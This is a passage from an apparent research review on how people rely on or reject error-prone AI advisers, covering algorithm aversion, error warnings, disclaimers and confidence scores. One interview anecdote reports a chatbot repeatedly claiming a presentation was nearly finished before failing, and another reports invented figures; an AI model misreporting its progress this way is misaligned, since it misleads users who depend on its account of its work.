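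The admissions model made large errors, so these results don't show that people reject a machine for any error at all. Its forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the truth only about 18 times in 100, and its average error was about 23 percentiles. If applicants' percentiles are evenly spread, guessing the 50th percentile every time would give an average error of about 25. Participants had read that the model was sophisticated, then watched it miss this often. It was reasonable for them to lose confidence in it, but they were wrong to bet on forecasts that were even less accurate.

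The airline model was much better, and seeing it perform had a weaker effect. The reported test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both forecasters and avoiding the model was about 0.38 and 0.23 in the two admissions studies that allow the comparison, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. The airline studies also recruited online workers instead of visitors to a university laboratory, so the model's quality may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

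Participants also had to use the model for all of the forecasts or none, so they could not accept its better forecasts and reject its worse ones. The experiments therefore measure willingness to use a system at all. They do not show whether seeing errors makes people better at judging individual recommendations.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) noted in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that most of the participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, so they were not averse to algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, even reported a general preference for algorithmic over human judgment. The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and change their minds when they see errors.

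### Obvious errors and strange ones

A mistake can put people off only if they notice it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. In two of their four experiments, one on numerical estimates and one on a language model's reasoning, people avoided the algorithm more after blatant mistakes than after equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. They reacted similarly to another person's blatant mistakes. In a third experiment, giving participants more expertise weakened the effect. The fourth repeated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion there. The researchers' conference abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the findings are suggestive for now.

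If these findings hold, people tend to abandon the systems whose errors are easiest to catch. Suppose the insurer tries two AI advisers, each right on 80 claims in 100. One makes blatant errors, such as recommending payment for an accident that happened after the policy expired. The other's 20 errors look just like good advice. If the clerk reads every recommendation, she can reject all of the first system's errors and get 100 claims right. With the second, she gets 80. Yet she is more likely to give up on the first, and may think well of the second because she never notices its errors. Giving up on the first makes more sense for delegated claims, because nobody reads those recommendations before they take effect and a blatant error does as much damage as a hidden one.

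A specific alert, which shows the clerk exactly why a recommendation is wrong, makes a hidden error obvious. It may therefore reduce her confidence in the system more than a vague alert would, even though it is more useful. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

Strange errors can also put people off an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people interpret an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. Someone who fails an easy sum is probably bad at maths, but the same inference can be wrong for an AI. On 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found each problem. Participants still lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

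Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat and about brands of baby food are both useless, but the first is understandable and the second is bizarre.

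About 450 current or expectant parents saw the reasonable errors and about as many saw the unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more after unreasonable errors. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% chose the chatbot after reasonable errors and 39% after unreasonable ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, though that is only about 15 people and 6 people. Dreyfuss and Raux had matched the answers for usefulness, so usefulness cannot explain the gap. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents probably turned down a good source of advice because its rare failures looked so odd.

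A later experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it may have missed a smaller one. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be.

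Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an AI that fails in ways humans don't, as long as they can predict its failures. In their experiment, all the failures fell at one end of the difficulty scale, so participants in either group could learn where the tool was weak. A parent who has seen a chatbot confuse car seats with baby food has no such pattern to learn from. This explanation would reconcile the two experiments, but nobody has yet varied the strangeness and predictability of failures separately.

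The number of failures affected bids less than it should have. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about the money, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four more failures should have lowered the bid by 20 cents but lowered it by only 6. Bids may have been low partly because writing a request took effort or because participants doubted they could do it well. Even so, the bids don't suggest that people overreact to each additional error. These participants mainly undervalued the tool when it worked well, much as the Los Angeles caseworkers left good suggestions unused.

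### Showing people an AI's weaknesses in advance

If unpredictable errors do the most damage, teaching users beforehand where an AI goes wrong might help. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI gave advice that was right on 80% of the reviews and highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice. Participants judged ten reviews, once before seeing the advice and once after, and later judged another ten.

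Between the two sets, three of the four groups practised "debugging" the AI on eight further reviews. They marked whether its advice was correct, adjusted its highlights where these seemed wrong, and then saw the right answers. One of these groups saw the AI's errors first, another saw its successes first, and the third saw both in random order. The fourth group judged the eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. He and colleagues hoped that debugging would teach participants to recognise when the AI was reliable.

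| | All debugging groups, before | After | Group that saw errors first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Moved to right advice (RAIR) | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept own right answer (RSR) | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

After the exercise, participants relied on the AI less, but no more accurately. RAIR fell by 8 points and RSR by 3. If the exercise had taught participants to recognise bad advice, RSR would have risen with little loss in RAIR. The rates correspond to a d′ of about zero before the exercise and slightly less than zero afterwards. The RSR figures are imprecise because each set contained only two wrong recommendations, but they show no sign of better discrimination. Participants ended up further below the 80% they would have scored by accepting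 every recommendation.

The evidence that debugging caused the fall is weaker. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes in reliance mostly were not. When He and colleagues compared the changes across all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant difference. Fatigue could explain part of the fall, because participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study.

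The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was, because it was right on only half of the debugging reviews. The researchers chose that figure partly to avoid revealing the AI's true accuracy. But someone who assumed the sample was representative would have had good reason to follow the advice less. Any training built from an AI's most instructive mistakes has this problem unless it also tells users how often such mistakes occur. Participants in this experiment underestimated the AI from the start. Across all groups, they estimated after each set that the AI had been right on about 5.8 reviews in ten, when the true number was 8.

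He et al. advise against giving users a bad first impression, but the evidence for this is weak because the order of the examples made no significant difference either.

### People who are not put off

Some people show no aversion to AI. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had 349 people in the UK judge whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, with a bonus for judging well. Some were told that the answers came from economists, some were told that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest were told nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Participants accepted answers attributed to chatbots about as readily as those attributed to economists, both on questions with a clear mathematical solution and on those that called for judgement.

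Antoniou backed up the first of these results with an equivalence test, but the margin was wide enough to count a difference of three-quarters of an answer out of five as equivalent. More importantly, participants got no feedback until the end, so they never saw either source make a mistake. The experiment is evidence that people aren't prejudiced against anything labelled as AI, which fits the early forecasting results, where people mostly chose the model until they saw it perform.

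The daily chatbot users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had seen mistakes. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". A business owner had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly confirmed that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had done so much for her in other ways.

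Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so their sample excluded people who had quit after a bad error. The interviews therefore can't show how common such tolerance is, but they do show that people may keep using a system they regard as unreliable if they value it enough for other reasons. Their reliance may still be misplaced. The student noticed the false figure only after a long exchange, then laughed it off and became no more cautious. An insurer that counted active users would see him as a success, although he might well miss the next invented figure.

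People may also avoid an AI because they dislike the process of using it. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway studied how people choose between a human agent and a chatbot. The agent always solves the problem, but customers have to queue. The chatbot answers at once but sometimes fails, and the customer then goes to the back of a queue for an agent. Participants' choices determined how long they actually waited. They used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to finish sooner.

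They behaved this way even when Kagan and colleagues removed every mention of chatbots and called the options Channel A and Channel B. The researchers therefore attribute most of the reluctance to the process, which has an uncertain length and may involve a transfer. They call this gatekeeper aversion. They found no algorithm aversion when they changed only the label and held the process and performance constant, although the label did reduce chatbot use further when waits were long. Aversion to the algorithm also grew somewhat when a real person answered customers through live chat, so tests that only describe a human alternative may underestimate it.

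Two inexpensive changes increased use of the chatbot: showing customers the average total wait for each option, and having the chatbot report truthfully when it could not handle a request. The second change helped only when waits were short.

Alerts can also change a process, such as by sending a doubtful claim to a second clerk or adding a screen to every decision. If clerks then used the AI less, the insurer might conclude that the alerts had destroyed their trust, even if the clerks only disliked the delay. The insurer could test this by adding the same delay without mentioning errors.

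### What keeps people using an AI after an error

Several remedies can make people willing to use an imperfect AI again. A designer of alerts also needs to know whether these remedies help people catch the AI's next error.

One remedy is to let people adjust the output. In the first of their 2016 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. It was chosen by 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and by 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People with these options made more accurate forecasts and earned more.

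A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much they could adjust the model's estimates. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A change of 2 percentiles can remove at most 11% of an average error of 17.5, so people with that limit could correct very little. They did better than people who couldn't adjust the estimates because more of them used the model. Allowing small adjustments made people more willing to use the model, which is valuable if it outperforms its users, but the result doesn't show that anyone spotted the model's errors.

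Participants in these two experiments had only read about the model's errors. In a third experiment, people used the model for a round of forecasts and learned how they had done before choosing a method for the next round. Those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Their higher opinion came from having some control, not from better performance by the model. Letting people adjust forecasts would presumably make a poor model more acceptable too. It also suits estimates and drafts better than yes-or-no advice, since a clerk who must either pay a claim or investigate it can't make a small adjustment.

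Another remedy is to counter the belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people tend to believe this of algorithms but not of humans. Participants who saw that an algorithm's performance had improved over time trusted it more, and they chose it more often when the choice had consequences for them. Giving the algorithm a name that suggested learning also helped.

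A system's record of improvement is evidence that users should take into account, but its name is not, because a name doesn't change the error rate. The clerk can't use either to work out which of today's recommendations is wrong. Telling her that the system learns can even make her less careful if she assumes it has already fixed the error she saw last week. It is therefore honest to tell users this only when the system does learn from its errors, and even then it mainly restores their acceptance of the system.

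Explaining why an AI errs seems more likely to help people detect its mistakes, but it can also make them trust it too much. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions of it unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. Participants apparently treated it as an excuse for the errors rather than a guide to finding them.

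The content of the explanation probably matters. If the insurer tells the clerk that claims are complicated and no system is perfect, it excuses the AI's errors without telling her what to check. If it tells her that the AI often misreads handwritten invoices, she can accept its advice on typed ones and look closely at the rest. An experiment would need to measure RAIR and RSR separately for each kind of invoice to show that she does this.

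Letting people contest an AI's errors works differently, because their challenges can change the system itself. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study of ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia automatically in 2010. Jason Thatcher and four co-authors analysed weeks of public debate about whether and how to approve it. The bot caught about 70% of vandalism, but it also overruled legitimate contributors, who objected. The developers responded by refining its rules and limiting its authority, and Wikipedia created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

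Of the four remedies, only this one came with fewer errors. But the study followed a single bot with no comparison group, and the bot might have improved anyway through ordinary development. ClueBot also acted on its own instead of advising someone, so the study does not show that any editor became better at judging a recommendation. The people who found its mistakes were those whose edits it had deleted, and they knew what they had written and had a reason to complain.

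That limits which errors an appeals process can find. A contributor will protest when a bot deletes a good edit, but vandals don't report the edits it misses. Similarly, honest customers would appeal when the insurer's AI wrongly sent their claims for investigation, and the insurer could correct those errors and the rules behind them. But nobody would appeal against the payment of a fraudulent claim, so the clerk would still have to catch those errors herself.

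## Does a general warning that the AI can be wrong help?

The easiest way for an insurer to help its clerk catch the AI's errors is to add a general warning. ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A warning like this takes a minute to write and requires no change to the AI. In some experiments, general warnings have led people to follow bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often. In others, they have changed almost nothing.

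### A warning before an easy task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more numerous colour determined whether the patient was ill. An AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", appeared above the picture. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples, and all 10 errors were on one type of sample, with a 40/60 mix of the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

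The first experiment split 175 students into three groups. One group read beforehand that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. The researchers had rounded the true error rate, which was 16.7%. In the second experiment, all 198 online participants read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and half also read a vaguer warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI.

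The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who made an error when the AI was right had rejected good advice. Vicente and Matute's error rates for each type of sample therefore show under-reliance as well as over-reliance. In the table below, the figures for right advice come from the mirror images of the wrong-advice samples. These had the same mix with the colours swapped, so they were about as hard. The d′ values are calculated from the first two columns of percentages.

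| Experiment and message | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice (mirror-image samples) | d′ | Made the AI's error later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 2.2 | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 | 15% |
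| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 | 24% |

The second experiment is the best evidence for general warnings. Participants who read the warning followed wrong advice much less often, and the difference was significant across the whole task (p = 0.005). They rejected right advice no more often than the other participants. On the easier samples, almost nobody in any experiment made mistakes. Vicente and Matute report that the groups in the first experiment did not differ where the AI was right. They give error rates but no statistical test for the second and third experiments, and those rates show at most a slight rise in under-reliance.

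In the third experiment, the same warning did very little while the AI was on. Users of the AI got 35% of the critical samples wrong without the warning and 32% with it, compared with 4% for people who worked without the AI. The warning therefore prevented only about a tenth of the errors that the bad advice caused. Over all 60 samples, unwarned users made about 3.9 mistakes on average, warned users 3.8, and people without the AI 1.9.

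It is unclear why the warning worked in one experiment but not the other, and the difference may be due to chance. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points in how often people followed wrong advice (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16). That is worthwhile for one sentence of text, but it would leave most of the over-reliance in place.

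Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's error into their own later work. Once the AI was off, unwarned users differed significantly from people who had never used it, while warned users did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing warned users with unwarned users, and that difference was not significant. The second experiment supports the claim better, since the warning halved the later errors.

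The task also made it hard for a warning to do harm. People could see the right answer in the picture and were better at the task than the AI, so someone who ignored all its advice would have done well. Vicente and Matute defend using an easy task by pointing out that organisations also use AI to save time or staff on work that people can do well themselves. That is fair, but we can infer little from their results about a clerk whose AI is right more often than she is. If a warning makes her more sceptical in general, she could reject good advice that she has no way to replace.

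### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In their first experiment, the group that read "20% wrong" followed bad advice least. The researchers analysed the critical samples in three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without. The only significant difference between groups was in the second block, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the uninformed group (p = 0.26) or the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997).

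The recommendation thus rests on one message having a statistically significant effect and the other not. This is weak evidence that the messages differ, because a small difference can put two groups on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Across all the critical samples with the AI on, the difference between the two messages was 7 percentage points. The standard deviations that Vicente and Matute report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +19, so stressing errors may be considerably better or no better.

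Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate give no sign that the accuracy message made them complacent. After the task, the "80% correct" group thought 35% of the recommendations had been wrong, while the "20% wrong" group thought 27% had been. The uninformed group's estimate of 22% was the closest to the truth, yet this group had followed the most bad advice. Evidently, people can have a fair idea of how often an AI is wrong and still accept its errors.

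Earlier findings on framing are mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that whether an aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect affected how people used it to spot a letter among other letters. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) made the same comparison with AI suggestions in the Desert Survival Problem, in which people rank items by how useful they would be to someone stranded in a desert. They found that both descriptions lowered trust and acceptance compared with no performance information, and that which one people read made no difference.

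One explanation for Kim and Song's result is that people who know nothing about an AI assume it is right more than 80% of the time. Either description would then lower their expectations. However, the result doesn't show that accepting less made users better off.

### Telling users how good their adviser is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of disclosing an AI's quality, and the role of expectations, in a lie-detection experiment. It used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants were paid for identifying the truthful one. For each of five transcripts, they made a first guess, saw an AI's guess, and could then keep their own or switch. The researchers sorted guesses by OpenAI's GPT-4 so that the adviser was right on 20%, 40% or 60%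 of the transcripts, where random guessing would be right on a third. Only some participants were told the adviser's accuracy.

Participants with the 20% adviser became less accurate than they had been on their own, unless they were told its accuracy. With the 40% adviser, participants did no better than on their own, even when they knew its accuracy. The 60% adviser improved their accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to participants' expectations. Participants had overestimated the two weaker advisers, but the best one was about as accurate as they expected, so they learned nothing new from its accuracy figure.

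Disclosing the worst adviser's accuracy worked even though it told participants nothing about single transcripts. If an adviser does worse than random guessing, the best policy is to stop taking its advice, and its overall accuracy is enough to justify that. Participants recovered their own accuracy but did not exceed it, so there is no sign that they could pick out the one guess in five that was right. With three contestants, a guess from an adviser that is right 20% of the time is a reason to prefer one of the other two. Participants could in principle have used this to gain more, but the rules only let them keep their first guess or adopt the AI's.

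Few organisations would knowingly deploy an adviser that bad, and if the adviser is better, the figure alone can't justify such a simple policy. The insurer's AI is right on 80 claims in 100. If the clerk would get only 62 right on her own, she would make 18 fewer correct decisions by rejecting all its advice.

Disclosure is still useful, because users often cannot work out an adviser's quality for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with advisers. Participants adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they learned the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The Los Angeles caseworkers were in a similar position, and their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its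 actual accuracy. Vicente and Matute's participants could judge the AI better because they could check it against the pictures.

Telling users that the AI can be wrong can only push them towards rejecting its advice, even if they already reject too much. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after reading a warning that it might be biased, and the warning could outweigh the model's demonstrated performance. A true accuracy figure can instead encourage users to accept more advice. It would have given the people who judged hotel reviews in He and colleagues' experiment a reason to do so, because they underestimated their AI.

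### How a warning that names no error can help to catch one

Signals are informative about a particular recommendation if they appear more often with wrong advice than with right advice. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds that the advice is wrong after a warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning when the advice is wrong ÷ chance of a warning when it is right)

A general warning applies to every recommendation, so both chances are 1 and it can't single out any claim. If it corrects the clerk's estimate of the AI's error rate, it does so equally for every claim, so on its own the correction can only move her threshold, as with warning A in the earlier example.

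The clerk's discrimination improves only if she gets information about the individual claim from somewhere else, and a warning may prompt her to look for it. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of Dell'Acqua's model, the effort of a check is set at 0.15, and the clerk believes the AI errs on 5% of claims. She checks nothing, because 0.15 exceeds the 0.05 chance of an error. A warning that convinces her of the true figure, 20%, makes her check everything. If her checks are reliable, she then rejects the wrong recommendations and accepts the right ones. Her d′ rises, even though the notice was the same on every claim, because the invoices and dates gave her information about each one.

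In this model, the same warning has no effect if a check costs 0.02, because she would already have been checking, or if it costs 0.25, because she still wouldn't start. It improves her discrimination only when the cost lies between her old estimate of the error rate and her new one, and only if the check can expose the error. Where checking is not worthwhile or she lacks the knowledge for it, a warned clerk can either keep accepting the advice or reject some of it on little more than a hunch.

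Vicente and Matute's task suited a general warning in both respects, because checking the AI's advice took only one careful look at the picture and nearly always gave the right answer. In their second experiment, warned participants accepted less bad advice and rejected no more good advice, as would be expected if they had checked more. Afterwards, 93% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors by the AI, compared with 82% of the unwarned. In the third experiment, where the warning had little effect, the figures were 85% and 81%. But the researchers did not measure how closely anyone looked at the pictures, so extra checking is a plausible but unproven explanation.

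### Disclaimers on every answer

Most chatbot users see a disclaimer that stays on the screen or comes with every answer, rather than a warning just before a task.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, in favour of the diagnosis they had not chosen. One group also saw the warning displayed prominently beside the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had so little credibility with these students that a warning could hardly lower it further. The students gave its advice a weight of 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice.

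The title claims more than this result can support. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The experiment could therefore show whether a warning makes students less willing to change their minds, but not whether it helps them recognise bad advice. The estimate is also imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.46 to 2.59) is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. This might be a sign of closer thought, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

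A disclaimer did better in one of two tasks that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave to 400 online participants. One task was to answer two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The other was to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

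On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the reminder accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than those who saw plain advice. A change of threshold alone cannot do both, so this result points to better discrimination. Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice accepted by the share of wrong advice accepted, and this ratio rose significantly. The ratio would be poor evidence by itself, because it can rise when people merely become more cautious. Warning A in the earlier example raises it from 1.06 to 1.16 without improving d′.

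This is still only one favourable result. Each group had about 100 people, who each answered two LSAT questions, and the accuracy of their final answers did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment also tested two other interventions and used several measures, which makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

In the estimation task, people who saw the reminder gave the advice less weight, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. This would make sense if disclaimers work by prompting people to check the advice, because people can check an AI's argument against an LSAT passage but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The wording may also have mattered, since "remember to verify", unlike "can make mistakes", is an instruction. Bo and colleagues tested neither explanation.

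They also caution that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect through habituation, as people stop responding to something they see repeatedly. The worry is reasonable, but these experiments can't settle it, because Bo and colleagues' participants saw the reminder only four times and Vicente and Matute's read their warning once. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, users followed the AI's bad advice more in the second block than in the first, with or without the warning. A single warning evidently didn't keep them vigilant for the whole session of about 13 minutes, but they could as easily have forgotten it as become used to it. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow people for weeks as they see the same disclaimer under a chatbot's answers.

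There is good reason to expect users to start ignoring a standing disclaimer, because it is the same for right and wrong answers and rereading it tells them nothing new. Ignoring it does no harm if they keep checking the answers, but they may stop checking too. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording within the conversation or showing the disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high. Showing it selectively would make it informative, because wrong answers would then be more likely than right ones to carry it.

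### Can a disclaimer raise trust?

Some researchers worry that disclaimers backfire, because users may see an AI that admits its limits as honest and so trust it more. *The Transparency Trap: How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions* (Todkar, 2026) makes this argument.

Fifty-two people read short advisory paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer. Others had one at the end in small or bold type, or in a banner at the top. The readers rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each paragraph, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Average trust was high, at 3.94.

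The obvious way to test the claim in the paper's title is to compare trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Todkar had 99 ratings of paragraphs without one but reports trust only by subject and by whether the paragraph used persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". High trust in paragraphs with a disclaimer doesn't show that the disclaimer raised it. The evidence that it did comes from open-ended comments, including one respondent's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. These comments show that some people see disclaimers this way, but not how many do or whether their trust rose as a result.

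The study also cannot show overconfidence, meaning more confidence than accuracy justifies, because Todkar did not vary whether the paragraphs were right and respondents made no decisions. He also sees signs of "banner blindness", in which people overlook familiar notices, because respondents reading about AI rated the influence of a banner at 3.11 and that of no disclaimer at 3.12. But respondents who saw no disclaimer could not meaningfully report that it moderately influenced them. Across all subjects, the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to its reported influence.

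The design therefore doesn't support the title, though the idea may be right. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an aid might err made people trust it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An experiment on disclaimers would have to show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the notice, and measure how many of each they accept.

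### The research behind a headline

TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (July 2026), based on a research review from June, reported that warning labels have weak and mixed effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) examines what happens when a company, hospital or public agency offers a chatbot that sometimes states plausible falsehoods. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, and notes that most studies measure only reliance. When a warning fails to change reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether users never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

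Blanchard and colleagues say that general warnings show the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. But only three of the 18 studies in their summary table tested a general warning or disclaimer. Kıyak and colleagues ran one, and Bo and colleagues ran another. In the third, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. The review does not include Vicente and Matute's experiments, and its summary of Bo and colleagues leaves out that the disclaimer improved reliance on the LSAT questions. "Mixed" is a fair description of this evidence, but "weak" depends largely on which studies were included and on their limited ability to detect effects.

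The evidence is also indirect, because Blanchard and colleagues draw mostly on laboratory tasks and acknowledge that studies of chatbots that organisations offer to customers or staff are rare. No experiment in the review tested TechRepublic's advice to keep audit trails and routes to a human reviewer as an alternative to warnings, though the advice may be sensible. The TechRepublic article is also less favourable to source citations than the review, which counts them among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier.

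Organisations have legal reasons to post disclaimers whatever their effect on users, but Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers offer limited legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues add that a company's marketing can undermine its own disclaimer. If the insurer tells the clerk that its AI has been thoroughly vetted, she has little reason to take a warning about possible mistakes seriously.

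Blanchard and colleagues think telling users where an AI tends to fail is more promising. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

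## Do alerts on particular answers work better?

Unlike a general warning, an alert can give the clerk information about the claim in front of her. Whether it does depends on how well the system can spot its own mistakes. One experiment tested the same alert with good and poor targeting, and only the well-targeted version clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Where alerts come from

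Most alerts start from a confidence score, a number for how likely the AI's answer is to be right. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), so a developer can look up the probability of the answer it gave. The developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or put the same question to it many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of low confidence. Alerts can also come from a separate checker, such as a second model or a simple program. The insurer's checker might compare the accident date with the policy dates and mark any recommendation to pay for an accident outside them.

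Different methods of measuring an AI's confidence can produce very different scores for the same answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle game in which a person describes pieces and an AI picks them out of 24 similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the intended piece 53% of the time, but its token probabilities for its picks averaged 97%. When the researchers separately asked it to distribute probability across all the pieces, it gave the piece it had picked 55% on average.

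A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, the AI should be right on 70% of the answers it scores at 70%. In the earlier example of motor and household claims, a score of 80% on every claim would be calibrated but wouldn't help the clerk decide which claims to check. Scores of 95% on the 60 motor claims and 57.5% on the 40 household claims would also be calibrated, and an alert on the low scores would mark 17 of the 20 errors, along with 23 correct recommendations.

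Developers can often use past cases to repair calibration, such as by converting a score of 97% to 53%. Separating right answers from wrong ones is harder. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the puzzle game, AUROC was 0.64 for the token probabilities and 0.65 for the separately stated beliefs. Asking the model to state its beliefs separately had greatly improved its calibration but not its ability to identify its own errors.

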